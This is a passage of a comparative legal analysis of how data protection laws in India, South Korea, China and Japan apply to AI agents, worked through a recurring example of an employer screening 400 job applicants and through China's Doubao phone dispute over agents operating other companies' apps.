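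The problem of strangers' data supports a narrow exception for data an agent encounters incidentally, but not a general rule that lets companies process data without consent by weighing their interests against the individual's. In recruitment, consent is hardly "free", because an applicant who refuses may lose the chance of a job.

The government could exempt AI companies from the Act's requirements without returning to Parliament. For the first five years after the Act commences, section 17 lets it exempt any class of data fiduciary from any provision for a specified period. This would be quick, but the Act does not require the government to add safeguards in exchange.

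### The hiring example before and after May 2027

If the employer runs its agent in December 2026, the new Act hardly constrains it. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates explains that section 43A of the Information Technology Act 2000 and the rules of 2011 still apply. These older provisions deal mainly with the security of sensitive data, and let people claim compensation when a company's negligence in protecting that data causes them loss. They class health information as sensitive, a category the new Act will not have, but they are about information that people provide and may not cover an illness the agent inferred. They give the 380 rejected applicants no right to contest the decision.

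After 13 May 2027, the employer must write an impact assessment only if the government has designated the employer a significant data fiduciary. The employer can rely on section 7(a) to process the CVs, because the applicants volunteered them to be considered for the post. The Act defines a specified purpose as one stated in a notice, so the employer should state the purpose in the job advertisement.

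Processing the mailbox is harder to justify. A referee volunteers her own details, but what she writes about the applicant is the applicant's data, so the employer should get the applicant's consent for it in the application form. The employer might instead argue that recruitment is one of "the purposes of employment" under section 7(i). The phrase is wide enough to include recruitment, but the section goes on to mention benefits for employees and does not mention applicants. Even a wide reading would not justify opening unrelated messages from strangers.

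The agent may not use the customer database, because customers who consented to the use of their data for a purchase did not consent to its use in assessing them for a job. The agent may read what applicants have published about themselves, but not everything others have published about them. If the agent adds a post about someone else with the same name to an applicant's file, and the employer uses that file to make a decision, the employer breaches its duty to ensure the data is accurate.

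The Act gives no special status to the inference about a chronic illness. It does not cover the forum post if the applicant wrote it herself and anyone could read it, but it probably does cover a post on a forum open only to registered patients. Either way, she neither volunteered nor published the agent's conclusion, so the employer appears to have no legal basis for recording it. Recording it clearly breaches Brazil's rules on health data, but whether it breaches India's Act depends on an interpretation that neither the Board nor any court has yet confirmed.

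Section 8(7) requires the employer to erase the notes in the agent's long-term memory once they have served their purpose, but the Rules require it to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year so that the government can request them. The employer must therefore move the notes to an archive that the agent cannot search. It would need the applicants' consent to reuse the notes for later vacancies.

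The 380 rejections are lawful if the data behind them was accurate and the employer had a legal basis for using it. An applicant can request the summary, ask for corrections and file a grievance, but by the time the Board finishes an inquiry somebody else will have the job. She will also be unable to claim compensation under section 43A once the Act repeals it in May 2027.

Sending the applications to a model abroad is comparatively easy. Section 16 permits transfers to any country the government has not restricted. However, the government may set conditions on making the data available to foreign states and may require significant data fiduciaries to keep certain data in India. The employer remains responsible for what the model company does on its behalf, regardless of their contract. The model company would normally need the applicants' consent to train its own products on the applications.

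## South Korea: a right to refuse automated decisions, and a guide written for agents

Unlike Brazil and India, South Korea lets people refuse some decisions an AI agent makes about them. The right depends on the legal basis for the decision, and an employer can usually arrange its recruitment so that applicants don't have it. The rule is in Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), which dates from 2011. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI) provides an English translation, *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023). The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), is writing a guide on agents, which it expects to publish in December 2026.

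PIPA has no express rule on foreign companies. According to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), the PIPC considers whether a company offers goods or services to people in Korea, whether its activities affect them, and whether it has an establishment there. An employer in Lisbon whose agent screens applicants in Seoul would therefore probably have to comply.

### When a person can refuse a decision

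Article 37-2 took effect in March 2024. It covers a decision only if a fully automated system processed the personal data and the outcome was final, as the law firm Lee & Ko explains in Chambers' *Concretizing Rights of Data Subjects in the AI Era*. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, describes full automation as the absence of "substantive human intervention". On that reading, Article 37-2 still applies to an agent's rejections of job applicants if a manager approves 380 of them in a minute, but not if a hiring committee reads the applications and treats the agent's scores as one source among several.

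The PIPC used AI job interviews as an example when it presented the draft rules in November 2023. It said applicants who thought such an interview unfair could reject the result, ask for an explanation or demand an interview without AI, as reported in Daum News' *Job applicants may legally reject AI interviews next year* (2023). The PIPC later planned guidelines on employers' duty to explain AI rejections, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to set up guidelines for responsible AI use in hiring* (2024). In September 2024, it issued a notice and a general guide on automated decisions.

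Job applicants have less protection than the example suggests. People can refuse an automated decision only if it significantly affects their rights or duties, and Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025) lists three exceptions: decisions based on consent, a legal provision or obligation, or a contract, including steps the person requested before signing it. A job application is such a request, and an employer can also ask for consent.

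People lose the right to refuse only if the company clearly told them beforehand, for instance in the consent form or contract, that it would make an automated decision, or if a law already provides for the decision, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *「개인정보 보호법 시행령」 개정안 국무회의 의결* (2024). An employer that mentions its agent in the application form therefore takes away applicants' right to refuse, which they would have kept if it had concealed the agent.

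The exceptions make some sense for a customer who can go to another shop. They are harder to defend in recruitment, where the alternative to accepting the agent's decision is not to apply. The right is most useful against companies that rely on legitimate interest. If a marketplace uses a fraud-detection agent on that basis and it blocks a seller's payments, the seller could refuse the decision.

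A company that receives a valid refusal must stop applying the decision or, if the person asks, have a human reconsider it. It can decline only if complying might unduly harm someone else's life, body, property or other interests. People who cannot refuse may still request an explanation or a review. PIPA mentions human involvement only as an example of a suitable response, so someone who asks for a review may not get a human reviewer.

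When the decision has a significant effect, the explanation must cover the result, the types of data used and how they influenced the result. For other decisions, the company may disclose only its general criteria. It has 30 days to respond and can extend this by up to 60 days for good reason. If it refuses a request, it must offer a way to object.

The company must also publish certain information on its website or in a similar place, whether or not anyone asks:

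- that it makes automated decisions, why, and about whom
- the types of personal data it uses and how they relate to the decision
- what the system considers and how it processes the main data
- any sensitive data or data about children under 14 that it uses, and the purpose
- how to refuse a decision or request an explanation

An employer can list the types of data only if it fixes the agent's sources beforehand.

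Article 37-2 does not cover automatic decisions that administrative authorities make under a separate public law statute, and the Credit Information Act has its own rule for credit scoring. Kim and Park's *Automated decision-making in South Korea* identifies another gap, for systems that profile people in several stages, as agents often do. If an agent scores 400 applicants and a manager interviews the best 20, the employer could argue that a human took part in the process, although nobody looked at the other 380. A more sensible test would be whether a human considered each rejected applicant.

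### Reusing data and passing it to outside tools

PIPA also restricts what an agent may do before it reaches a decision. A company must state its purposes explicitly and collect only the minimum data for them. Article 16 requires the company to prove that it collected only the minimum, which will be difficult if its agent read a whole mailbox to find one message. PIPA defines processing to include generating, connecting and searching personal data, so the law applies when an agent links two databases or draws a conclusion about someone.

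The legal bases resemble Brazil's, but legitimate interest is harder to use. The company's interest must be "manifestly superior" to the person's rights, which is a stricter test than the GDPR's.

Article 15(3) lets a company use data without new consent in ways reasonably related to the original purpose. The company must consider whether the new use disadvantages the person and whether it has protected the data, for example by encryption. Under Article 18, a private company generally needs separate consent or a provision in another law to use data for an unrelated purpose, except in emergencies.

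Article 17 sets separate rules for disclosing data to a third party. A company that asks for consent must name the recipient, the recipient's purpose, the data and the retention period. It doesn't need consent if, for instance, it collected the data under a legal obligation or a legitimate interest and the disclosure serves the same purpose. This exception doesn't cover data collected for a contract, which the company can disclose only with consent or by showing that the disclosure is reasonably related to the original purpose. A processor is not a third party under this article, but the company needs a contract with it and must disclose who it is.

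Suppose an online furniture shop uses an agent to handle complaints, and a customer reports a broken wardrobe door. The agent sends her data to three recipients, and although each transfer may be an ordinary tool call to the agent, the legal requirements differ. It first sends her address to a courier that collects the door on the shop's behalf, which needs no new consent. It then books an independent carpenter and gives him her name and telephone number. Because he is a third party and the shop holds these details because of a contract, the shop must have her consent or show that the repair is reasonably related to her purchase, which it probably is. Finally, the agent sends her messages to an outside service that predicts which customers will make expensive claims and keeps the messages for its own use. The shop needs separate consent for this, because it is disclosing her data for a new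 purpose.

The PIPC (2026) acknowledged in August that companies might need to obtain new consent when agents connect with each other or with outside tools. It regards this as a limitation of consent-based law and plans to announce a reform by the end of the year. But the law is only part of the problem, since the PIPC also observes that superficial consent practices persist even though PIPA now accepts more alternatives to consent. The most awkward rule for agents is probably Article 17, which does not list contracts among the grounds for giving personal data to another company. An agent that books or buys something for a customer often has to share her details in this way. Parliament could add contracts to Article 17 without relaxing the rules on new purposes.

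The PIPC's guidelines on generative AI, issued in August 2025, already contain some advice that applies to agents. According to Shin & Kim, the guidelines recommend defining a specific purpose, anticipating misuse, controlling access through external interfaces and adding safeguards when a model draws on outside databases. In July, the PIPC (2026) issued guidelines for public bodies that go further, advising them to check for a legal basis before connecting an AI system to another organisation's database, and to apply purpose limitation to what the system infers as well as to what they collected.

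An amendment that parliament passed in August 2026 will help developers of agents more than deployers. From 9 March 2027, it will let organisations develop AI using personal data they lawfully collected for another purpose, with the PIPC's approval and extra safeguards (PIPC, *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly*, 2026). Park (박, 2026) reports in *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정…필요성 소멸 시 정보 파기해야* that a draft decree would require these organisations to appoint a responsible person and destroy data they no longer need. Since the exception is for developing AI, the furniture shop could not use it to justify its agent's daily use of customers' data.

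### What 15 organisations find unclear

The PIPC's guide on agents will draw on interviews with 15 organisations in South Korea and abroad that develop or use AI. Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at the technical university KAIST, conducted the interviews over about six weeks from July 2026. He presented the results on 23 September to a council through which the PIPC consults academics, companies, lawyers and civic groups. *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대* (Choi [최], 2026) reports that the organisations used agents for tasks such as software development, customer support and searching internal company knowledge.

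People usually gave final approval for payments and other transactions, changes to personal data, sending data outside the organisation, and changes to access rights. Requiring human approval for these actions makes sense because they can do immediate damage. But the list does not include reading files, combining records or drawing conclusions about people, and an agent can breach purpose limitation by doing any of these without needing approval.

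The organisations could name more than one area in which they were unsure how the law applied:

| Legal uncertainty | Organisations naming it, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| The status of each party and who is responsible | 8 |
| How much of a user's authority an agent may have | 7 |
| The permitted purpose of data the agent generates or combines | 6 |
| How long to keep conversation records and long-term memory, and when to destroy them | 6 |

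The survey covered so few organisations that the difference between eight and six means little. All of them develop or use AI, so the survey does not show what their customers or employees would find unclear. It is more useful as a list of questions for the guide than as a ranking.

Bang (방, 2026), in *AI에이전트 시대, 프라이버시보호는?*, reports that the organisations considered excessive permissions and prompt injection major risks. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. The organisations' safeguards included minimal access rights, two-factor authentication, isolated test environments and security reviews before launch. Some also controlled access with a permission system outside the model.

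Kim wants the guide to specify which tasks an agent may perform without approval, how long organisations may keep logs and memory, and how developers, service providers and tool providers should divide responsibility. He also wants principles that vary with an agent's autonomy and risk rather than uniform rules. It will be hard to provide both, because a company that wants to know whether it may keep an agent's notes for six months will get little help from a principle of proportionate retention.

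### The guide due in December 2026

The PIPC had not published the guide as of 7 December 2026. Its chair, Song Kyung-hee, told reporters that day that the guide would appear within the month, according to *송경희 개보위원장 "AI 에이전트, 최소한의 개인정보에만 접근해야"* (Ahn [안], 2026).

Song was clearest about data minimisation. She considers it very important that an agent has access only to the minimum data it needs to carry out an instruction, and she warned that if it goes beyond that, the company may be collecting data without valid consent. This would be a useful test for a precise instruction. If a customer asks an agent to change a delivery date, the agent needs her order but not her past complaints, even if the shop lawfully holds both. The test is weaker for "find the best candidates", because almost any information about an applicant might help. The guide would be more useful if it required the deployer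 to narrow such an instruction before the agent starts.

Song also stressed the responsibility of developers and service providers. She said that when an agent connects to outside tools, one question will be whether these companies have taken the safety measures required of a controller. Her remarks concern the problem eight of the organisations named, but they do not settle how the companies involved would share responsibility.

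The guide will mainly clarify how PIPA applies to agents. Song acknowledged that some aspects of agents do not clearly fit the existing law and may need further rules. The PIPC wants to keep any such rules consistent with those of other countries. The guide will probably also address agents' memory. In March, the PIPC raised concerns about sensitive data building up in memory and about an agent's authority expanding as it links more services, according to MLex's *South Korean regulator explores privacy risks from emerging agentic AI systems* (2026). Regulators' guidance is not legally binding in South Korea, but Chambers describes it as the practical standard for enforcement.

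### The hiring example under PIPA

A private employer with 400 applicants does not have to write an impact assessment. PIPA requires one only from public institutions with large collections of data, such as sensitive data about 50,000 people. The 2025 guidelines do advise one for large-scale or sensitive processing. A law on AI, in force since January 2026, classifies systems for employment decisions as high-impact. Its duties fall on businesses that provide AI products or services, so they apply more clearly to the agent's supplier than to the employer.

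The agent can read the CVs because the applicants requested this step before a possible contract. Legitimate interest may cover a referee's letter, but the employer could hardly prove that it needed unrelated messages from colleagues and strangers. The employer also needs separate consent to use the old customer database, because assessing someone for a job is not reasonably related to selling them something.

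The Fair Hiring Procedure Act bars employers from asking applicants about their height, weight, region of origin, marital status or property, or about their relatives' education and jobs, according to Baker McKenzie's *Data Processing in the Employment Context* (2025). An agent searching the web could find much of this on social media. The ban would achieve little if employers could look up the answers, so they should keep these facts out of the agent's searches and notes. PIPA requires an employer to tell applicants, on request, where it obtained data about them, and the answer could reveal that the agent had found someone else with the same name.

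The inference about a chronic illness is a clear breach, because health data is sensitive and the employer needs separate consent or a law that permits its use. PIPA expressly covers generating data, so the employer can't argue that it never collected the diagnosis. If the guess is wrong, the employer also breaches its duty to keep data accurate.

Once the employer has filled the post, it must destroy the agent's notes without delay unless another law requires it to keep them. Any notes it keeps for that reason must be stored separately. It would normally need the applicants' consent to keep the notes for later vacancies. An applicant can request access to the notes about them, and the employer must normally give it within 10 days. The applicant can then ask the employer to correct or erase the notes.

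The 380 rejections are fully automated decisions, but PIPA does not forbid them. The applicants can refuse the rejections only if the employer failed to tell them clearly about the agent beforehand. Otherwise they can request only an explanation and a review.

An applicant who gets no satisfactory answer can go to the Personal Information Dispute Mediation Committee, which normally has 60 days to propose a settlement. If the employer doesn't respond to the proposal within 15 days, the law treats it as having accepted. Applicants with the same complaint can seek collective mediation, and if the employer rejects the outcome, certain consumer and civic groups can sue to stop the practice. These groups can't claim damages for the applicants, who would each have to sue separately. The employer would then have to prove that it was not at fault.

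The employer can send the applications to a model hosted abroad without separate consent if it needs the model company as a processor to conclude or perform a contract with the applicants and if it discloses the transfer in its privacy policy. In July 2024 the PIPC fined a Chinese e-commerce company about 2 billion won, partly for transferring personal data abroad without users' consent. If the model company wants to train its own products on the applications, it needs the applicants' consent or, from March 2027, possibly the PIPC's approval under the new exception.

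## China: user consent, platform permission and a national policy on agents

Under China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, job applicants keep the right to refuse an automated decision even if the application form mentions the employer's AI agent, whereas in South Korea an employer can remove that right by mentioning the agent in the form. The PIPL also requires employers to write an impact assessment before they start using the agent, which Brazil, India and South Korea do not generally require of private employers. But public debate over agents in China has mostly been about phones, and about whether an assistant that operates other companies' apps needs those companies' permission as well as the user's.

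The PIPL covers processing in China. It also applies abroad when an organisation offers products or services to people in China, or analyses or assesses their behaviour. An employer in Lisbon that screens applicants in Shanghai is probably assessing their behaviour, so it would have to comply and appoint a representative in China.

### What the PIPL requires of an agent

Article 6 combines purpose limitation with data minimisation. A controller must have a clear and reasonable purpose, collect only the minimum data needed for it, and choose the method that affects the person least. The choice of method matters because an agent can often get the same result in several ways. To book a flight, it could query the airline's booking interface or take screenshots of the airline's app, which would also capture any private message that pops up. *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026), by an associate professor of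 law at Wuhan University, applies Article 6 to an agent told to buy a train ticket. On its reading, the agent may search, choose a seat and pay, but may not look through the user's chats or photo album.

Article 13 does not include legitimate interest among its legal bases. Besides consent, a company will mostly rely on a contract with the person, a legal duty, staff management under lawful workplace rules, or the reasonable use of data that is already public. If a company relies on consent and then changes the purpose or method of processing, or the types of data, it must ask again. An agent that turns out to need more data halfway through a task therefore faces much the same difficulty as in India.

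The PIPL requires "separate consent" for riskier uses, meaning a specific agreement that a company cannot include in its general terms. A company that relies on consent needs this to use sensitive data, pass data to another controller or send it abroad. Sensitive data is data whose leak or misuse could easily harm people's dignity, safety or property. The law's examples include health, biometrics, religion, bank accounts, location tracking and any data about a child under 14. Handing data to a processor requires a contract and supervision, but no separate consent.

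The law firm Reed Smith points out that an agent working from screenshots collects everything on the screen, including data that never appears in its output. The firm calls this "silent collection" and advises companies to include it in their compliance reviews.

Article 24 requires automated decisions to be transparent and their results to be fair. When such a decision significantly affects a person's rights and interests, the person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The article makes no exception for consent or contracts. It does not define "solely", set a deadline or require a human to make the new decision.

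Article 55 requires an impact assessment before a company uses sensitive data, makes automated decisions, gives data to a processor or another controller, or sends it abroad. Most agents that handle other people's data will do at least one of these. The assessment must examine whether the purpose and method are lawful and necessary, how they could affect people, and whether the safeguards match the risk. The company must keep the assessment for at least three years.

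The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, coordinates enforcement. Fines for serious breaches can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. A person who suffers harm can also sue for damages, and the company must then prove it was not at fault.

### How the Doubao phone operated other companies' apps

In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the manufacturer ZTE released a phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built into the operating system. Apps on a phone normally cannot see or control each other. Sacks explains in *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (2026) that the phone gave Doubao a system-level permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which let it read the screen and tap buttons as if it were the user. Doubao could therefore work inside apps whose developers had never given it an interface.

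For a task that needed planning, the phone sent an image of the screen to ByteDance's cloud at each step. The model there chose the next action, and the phone carried it out. An industry expert told a Chinese newspaper that the servers neither stored these images nor used them for training. Long-term memory was off by default. If the user switched it on, preferences such as how they take their coffee were stored on the phone.

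Many of China's biggest apps blocked the assistant within days, including Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and its payment affiliate Alipay. Tencent said the phone had triggered high-risk security controls in WeChat, its messaging and payments app. Banks could not distinguish the assistant's actions from the customer's, which makes fraud harder to detect. Users were worried too. In a widely shared video, someone found their bank balance visible on other devices logged in to Doubao. The video shows that financial information could spread further than the user expected, though it does not prove that ByteDance kept the data.

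### Does an agent need the app's permission as well?

The "dual permission" rule requires an agent that enters an app on a user's behalf to have both the user's consent and permission from the company that runs the app. The PIPL contains no such rule. The Wuhan professor traces the rule to court decisions that applied the general clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law when China had little legislation on data.

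In the best-known decision, from 2016, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled against Maimai, a professional networking app that had taken users' data from the microblogging platform Weibo. It held that a developer using a platform's open interface needs the platform's permission as well as the users' consent. But Maimai had also collected data about people who had never joined its service and kept using data after its agreement with Weibo ended, which makes its case rather different from that of an agent ordering lunch through its user's own account.

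The privacy argument for dual permission is partly that users can consent only for themselves, while a WeChat conversation also contains the other person's messages. The PIPL exempts what individuals do for personal or family purposes, so the user may have no duties towards that person, although ByteDance does. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University, whom Sacks quotes, warns that users seeking convenience put information once scattered across apps "into the hands of a single system-level intelligent agent". Ordinary users are badly placed to judge an agent's security, but an app company can at least refuse agents whose security is poor.

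Critics reply that the rule mostly protects incumbents. Platforms earn money from traffic and advertising, and they lose both when an agent goes straight to the product. The Wuhan professor adds that an agent company would need permission from the operators of thousands of apps, some of them its competitors. It would also be odd if users could lawfully press a button themselves but not have an agent press it for them. The rule would be hardest on older and disabled people, who may be unable to use a complicated app without an agent.

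Most speakers at a Fudan University seminar agreed that an agent doing everyday tasks with the user's consent should not also need the platform's permission, according to *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* (宁, 2026). They accepted extra checks for payments and other sensitive transactions. One speaker argued that a dominant platform that blocks agents without good reason could breach competition law, though another noted that dominance is hard to prove in China. Speakers also cited an American appeals court that lifted an injunction against the AI company Perplexity in August 2026, reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's site.

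The critics are right that dual permission is a poor way to protect privacy. Tencent's permission does not replace the consent of the other person in the chat, and Tencent could grant or refuse it for purely commercial reasons. Restricting which screens an agent may read and processing chats on the phone would protect that person better. Banks have a better case for a veto because they have to distinguish their customers' instructions from a thief's.

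Even without a dual permission requirement, agents' access to platforms would still be restricted. Since 2025 the Anti-Unfair Competition Law has prohibited companies from using improper means, such as fraud or circumventing technical controls, to obtain data that another company lawfully holds. The professor reads this as a rule about conduct, which makes prior permission unnecessary. But a platform could use technical controls to block agents, and an agent that circumvented them might break the law even with the user's consent. A lawyer at the Fudan seminar took a middle position, arguing that courts should weigh the benefit to users against the harm to competition.

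### The compromise on the second phone

ByteDance gave some ground before any general rule required it. A second Doubao phone went on sale on 14 September 2026 with a protocol through which developers can refuse the assistant access to a whole app, to particular pages or to particular kinds of task. Zhang (张颖, 2026), in *阿宝、小微和豆包*, compares it with the assistants that Tencent and Alipay launched in June:

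| Assistant | What the app or service developer decides | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| WeChat's Xiaowei | Whether to join, and what to open to the assistant | Whether to allow data to move between services; the user also makes payments and publishes posts personally |
| Alipay's Abao | Included by default, unless the developer declares otherwise | One switch opens all services; payments and medical insurance need separate confirmation |
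| Doubao on the second phone | May refuse in whole or part; after 30 days' notice, silence counts as permission, in stages according to risk | Whether to let the assistant operate the phone |

Doubao's treatment of silence is legally doubtful. As Zhang notes, China's Civil Code treats silence as a declaration of intent only where the law, an agreement or the parties' usual dealings provide for it. Alipay's single switch raises the same problem, because many users will never look through the settings to turn individual services off.

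The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has since moved closer to dual permission. Xinhua's *加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reports that a ministry notice of 6 November seeks to have app developers declare whether they agree to agents operating their apps. The notice covers phones, tablets and wearable devices with preinstalled agents. Manufacturers must test how the agent works with the device before the device can get a network licence, and must report major changes afterwards, according to 每经网's report on the notice (2026). The notice gives developers an official way to refuse, but it does not protect the people whose messages appear on the screen.

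### The Implementation Opinions of May 2026

On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the industry ministry and the state planning commission issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*, a national policy on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a full English translation. The policy defines agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. It promotes their use in 19 fields, from farming to courts, and calls for safeguards.

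Clause 6 divides decisions into three levels:

- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions the agent may make once the user has authorised it
- decisions the agent may make autonomously

Users must keep the right to know what the agent does autonomously and have the final say over it, and the agent must not exceed its authority. The Opinions do not specify which actions belong to each level. On a phone, for example, entering a payment password might be reserved for the user, placing an order might require authorisation, and comparing prices might be left to the agent.

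The three levels divide power between the agent and its user. In recruitment the user is the employer, so clause 6 does not protect the applicant. An employer could authorise its agent to reject every applicant without an interview and still comply with the levels. Applicants have to rely on Article 24 of the PIPL instead.

Clause 11 varies oversight by risk. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may operate and can require registration, testing and product recalls. For everyday office work and entertainment, the policy relies mainly on self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

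The Opinions have no effective date and no penalties, and most of their clauses instruct officials to study, explore or encourage something. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) also describes them as guidelines. Some commentaries nevertheless present them as binding rules in force since 15 July 2026. That date probably comes from the CAC's measures on AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* gives 15 July as the start date of those measures.

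The Opinions are therefore a policy document, and a company cannot breach them as it can breach the PIPL. They still matter, because the bodies that issued them also write binding rules and license products. For example, the Opinions proposed digital identities for agents, and six months later the ministry's notice called for a unique identity code for agents on phones. The lawyer Wang Xinrui, quoted in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, expects narrow laws on typical risks to follow.

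### Security guidelines and industry pacts

On 1 July 2026, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued guidelines on deploying and using agents. They cover everything from the decision to adopt an agent to its removal, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. Discussing the March draft, Reed Smith recommended that companies define prohibited uses and approval procedures, and keep a register of what each agent can access and who is responsible for it. Hong Kong's regulator, the PCPD, based a security checklist on the final version. The checklist's steps include installing agents only from official sources.

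The guidelines are voluntary. In the preface to *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), another guide in the same series, TC260 describes the series as technical documents that offer practical guidance. A company that ignored the guidelines might still find it harder to show that it had taken the security measures the PIPL requires. The guidelines are more useful against attackers than against a deployer that wants to use data for a new purpose.

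Also in July, the China Internet Association released a pact on how agents collect, process and use personal data. Its 31 first signatories include Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcengine (ByteDance's cloud business), according to TechNode. Companies from both sides of the Doubao dispute signed it, which suggests that its commitments leave the question of platform permission open. A second pact, on trust and connections between agents, followed in November at the World Internet Conference. Its 20 founders include Huawei, Tencent, Ant, Alibaba and ByteDance's video app Douyin, according to *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (People's Daily Online, 2026). Both pacts are self-regulation, and neither gives individuals enforceable rights like those in the PIPL.

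### How far the rules restrain the state's own agents

The PIPL applies to state bodies, which may use personal data only with legal authority and only as far as their duties require. In this respect it is stricter than India's Act, which lets the government exempt a state body altogether. But Chinese state bodies do not need consent to use data for their statutory duties, and they need not inform people if doing so would obstruct those duties. The turnover-based fines are designed for companies, but if a state body breaks the rules, a higher body or the regulator can order it to stop and have the responsible officials disciplined.

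Government policy encourages officials to use agents. The Opinions promote them for administrative approvals, for recognising "abnormal behavior" in the name of public security, and for "public opinion guidance" online. The internet regulator's earlier *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application*, translated by CSET, encourages government offices to use AI models to make surveillance more effective. Shanghai's procurement website (上海政府采购网) has advertised a contract worth up to 66 million yuan for agents that the city's departments would share.

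The clearest limits on state agents are for courts. A guide written with a Shenzhen court, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (Meng and Liu, 孟 and 刘, 2026), restricts agents to an assisting role and warns that judges could lose their core powers to them. Someone refused a permit by an agent could in principle also invoke Article 24. A person flagged as suspicious by a police agent may never learn of it, and so may never have the chance to invoke the article. The PIPL therefore restrains state agents less in surveillance than where they deal with people openly.

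### The hiring example under the PIPL

The employer with 400 applicants must write an impact assessment before starting the agent. Either making automated decisions or sending the applications to an outside model company is enough to require one.

The agent can read the CVs because this is necessary to conclude a contract with the applicants, or because they consented. The staff management basis is less suitable, since it depends on workplace rules or collective agreements that do not normally bind applicants. Access to the mailbox is harder to justify than in Brazil or South Korea because the employer cannot rely on legitimate interest. The employer should ask applicants to agree to references in the application form, and keep the agent away from everything else. Under Reed Smith's idea of silent collection, opening a stranger's message is a problem even if the agent does not use it.

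Using the customer database requires fresh consent, as in South Korea. For web searches, Article 27 of the PIPL allows reasonable use of lawfully public data unless the person has objected, but requires consent when the use significantly affects the person's rights and interests. Losing a job opportunity probably counts as such an effect, so the employer should get consent before the agent searches. The employer should also check that the results are about the right person, because the PIPL requires it to avoid harming people through inaccurate data.

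Inferring that an applicant has a chronic illness breaches the PIPL unless the applicant gave separate consent and the employer can show a specific purpose and a real need. A wrong inference should also count as sensitive data, because the PIPL defines sensitive data by the harm that a leak or misuse could cause.

The employer may keep the agent's notes only for the shortest time necessary, and must delete them once it has filled the post unless another law requires it to keep them. It needs applicants' consent to reuse the notes for later vacancies. Applicants can ask to see the notes, copy them and have mistakes corrected.

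The 380 rejected applicants can demand an explanation and refuse the result, whatever they agreed to in the form. The employer would then have to decide in some other way, because otherwise the right to refuse would have no effect. But the employer need not keep the job open in the meantime. If the employer rejects a request, the applicant can sue.

Before sending the applications to a model abroad, the employer must inform the applicants, normally get their separate consent, and have a contract with the model company. Reed Smith explains that larger transfers, and any that include sensitive data, also need an official security assessment, a filed standard contract or certification. Four hundred ordinary CVs are probably too few to trigger this extra requirement, but a single note about an applicant's illness could. Using a model hosted in China would avoid the rules on transfers abroad.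 If the model company wants to train its own products on the applications, the employer needs the applicants' separate consent to share them for that purpose, wherever the model is hosted.

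## Japan, Singapore and Hong Kong: purpose rules without a right against automated decisions

The data protection laws of Japan, Singapore and Hong Kong give people no general right to refuse an automated decision, contest it or have a human review it. India's law has a similar gap. People can usually see and correct the data an organisation holds about them, but the organisation does not have to reconsider its decision afterwards. These laws therefore restrict an AI agent mainly through rules on the data it uses, which cover purpose, consent, accuracy and security. An agent that reads accurate data for its stated purpose can reject a job applicant for a poor reason without breaching these rules, although another law, such as one against discrimination, may forbid the rejection.

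In 2026, Japan's parliament amended its data protection law to make AI development easier and to penalise some misuse of data. Singapore and Hong Kong issued advice, much of it about AI agents.

### Japan: a stated purpose and four cases that need consent

Japan's data protection law is the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI). Its regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), has the same English name as South Korea's. A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026) explains that a company generally does not need consent to collect and use personal data if it specifies its purpose and notifies people of it. The company does need consent to collect sensitive data, give personal data to a third party, send it abroad or change the stated purpose, though each rule has exceptions.

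Purpose rules suit agents better than India's law does. A travel agency whose stated purpose is to arrange customers' trips can let its AI agent read their past bookings without asking them again. The agent can also take steps that nobody planned, as long as they serve that purpose. How much the rules restrict an agent therefore depends on how narrowly the business words its purpose.

A company can also change its purpose for using data without consent if the new purpose is reasonably related to the old one. The law firm Miyake, in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成AI* (2026), observes that AI companies often collect data to train a model and then use the same data for testing, sales demonstrations or customers' own versions of the model. It is unclear how many of these uses count as related.

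The APPI covers foreign companies that handle data about people in Japan in connection with offering them goods or services. A job vacancy is arguably neither a good nor a service, as under India's law, so an employer in Lisbon whose agent screens applicants in Tokyo may be outside the APPI.

Members of Japan's parliament asked in 2026 whether the country needed GDPR-style rules on profiling, since companies could use AI analysis to decide on jobs, loans and insurance. The government pointed to discrimination laws and to Article 19 of the APPI, which bans uses of data that could encourage unlawful or unjust acts, according to Miyake's *令和8年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告* (2026). Article 19 could apply to an employer that uses an agent to exclude an ethnic group, but it hardly helps an applicant whose CV the agent misunderstood. Both houses passed resolutions asking the government to keep studying the question.

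### When a model company is not a third party

Most deployers use a language model run by another company, so their agents constantly send that company personal data. Under Japan's APPI, sharing personal data with a third party normally requires each person's consent. Deployers avoid this requirement through "entrustment", the APPI's term for having another company process data on one's behalf. The model company then does not count as a third party, but the deployer must supervise it.

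When an accounting firm's agent sends clients' invoices to a model company that uses them only to return bookkeeping entries, the transfer is entrustment. If the model company also uses the invoices to train its next general model, it goes beyond the work it was given. Legal 500's *Japan* describes uncertainty over whether AI providers were processors in this sense as one reason for the 2026 amendments.

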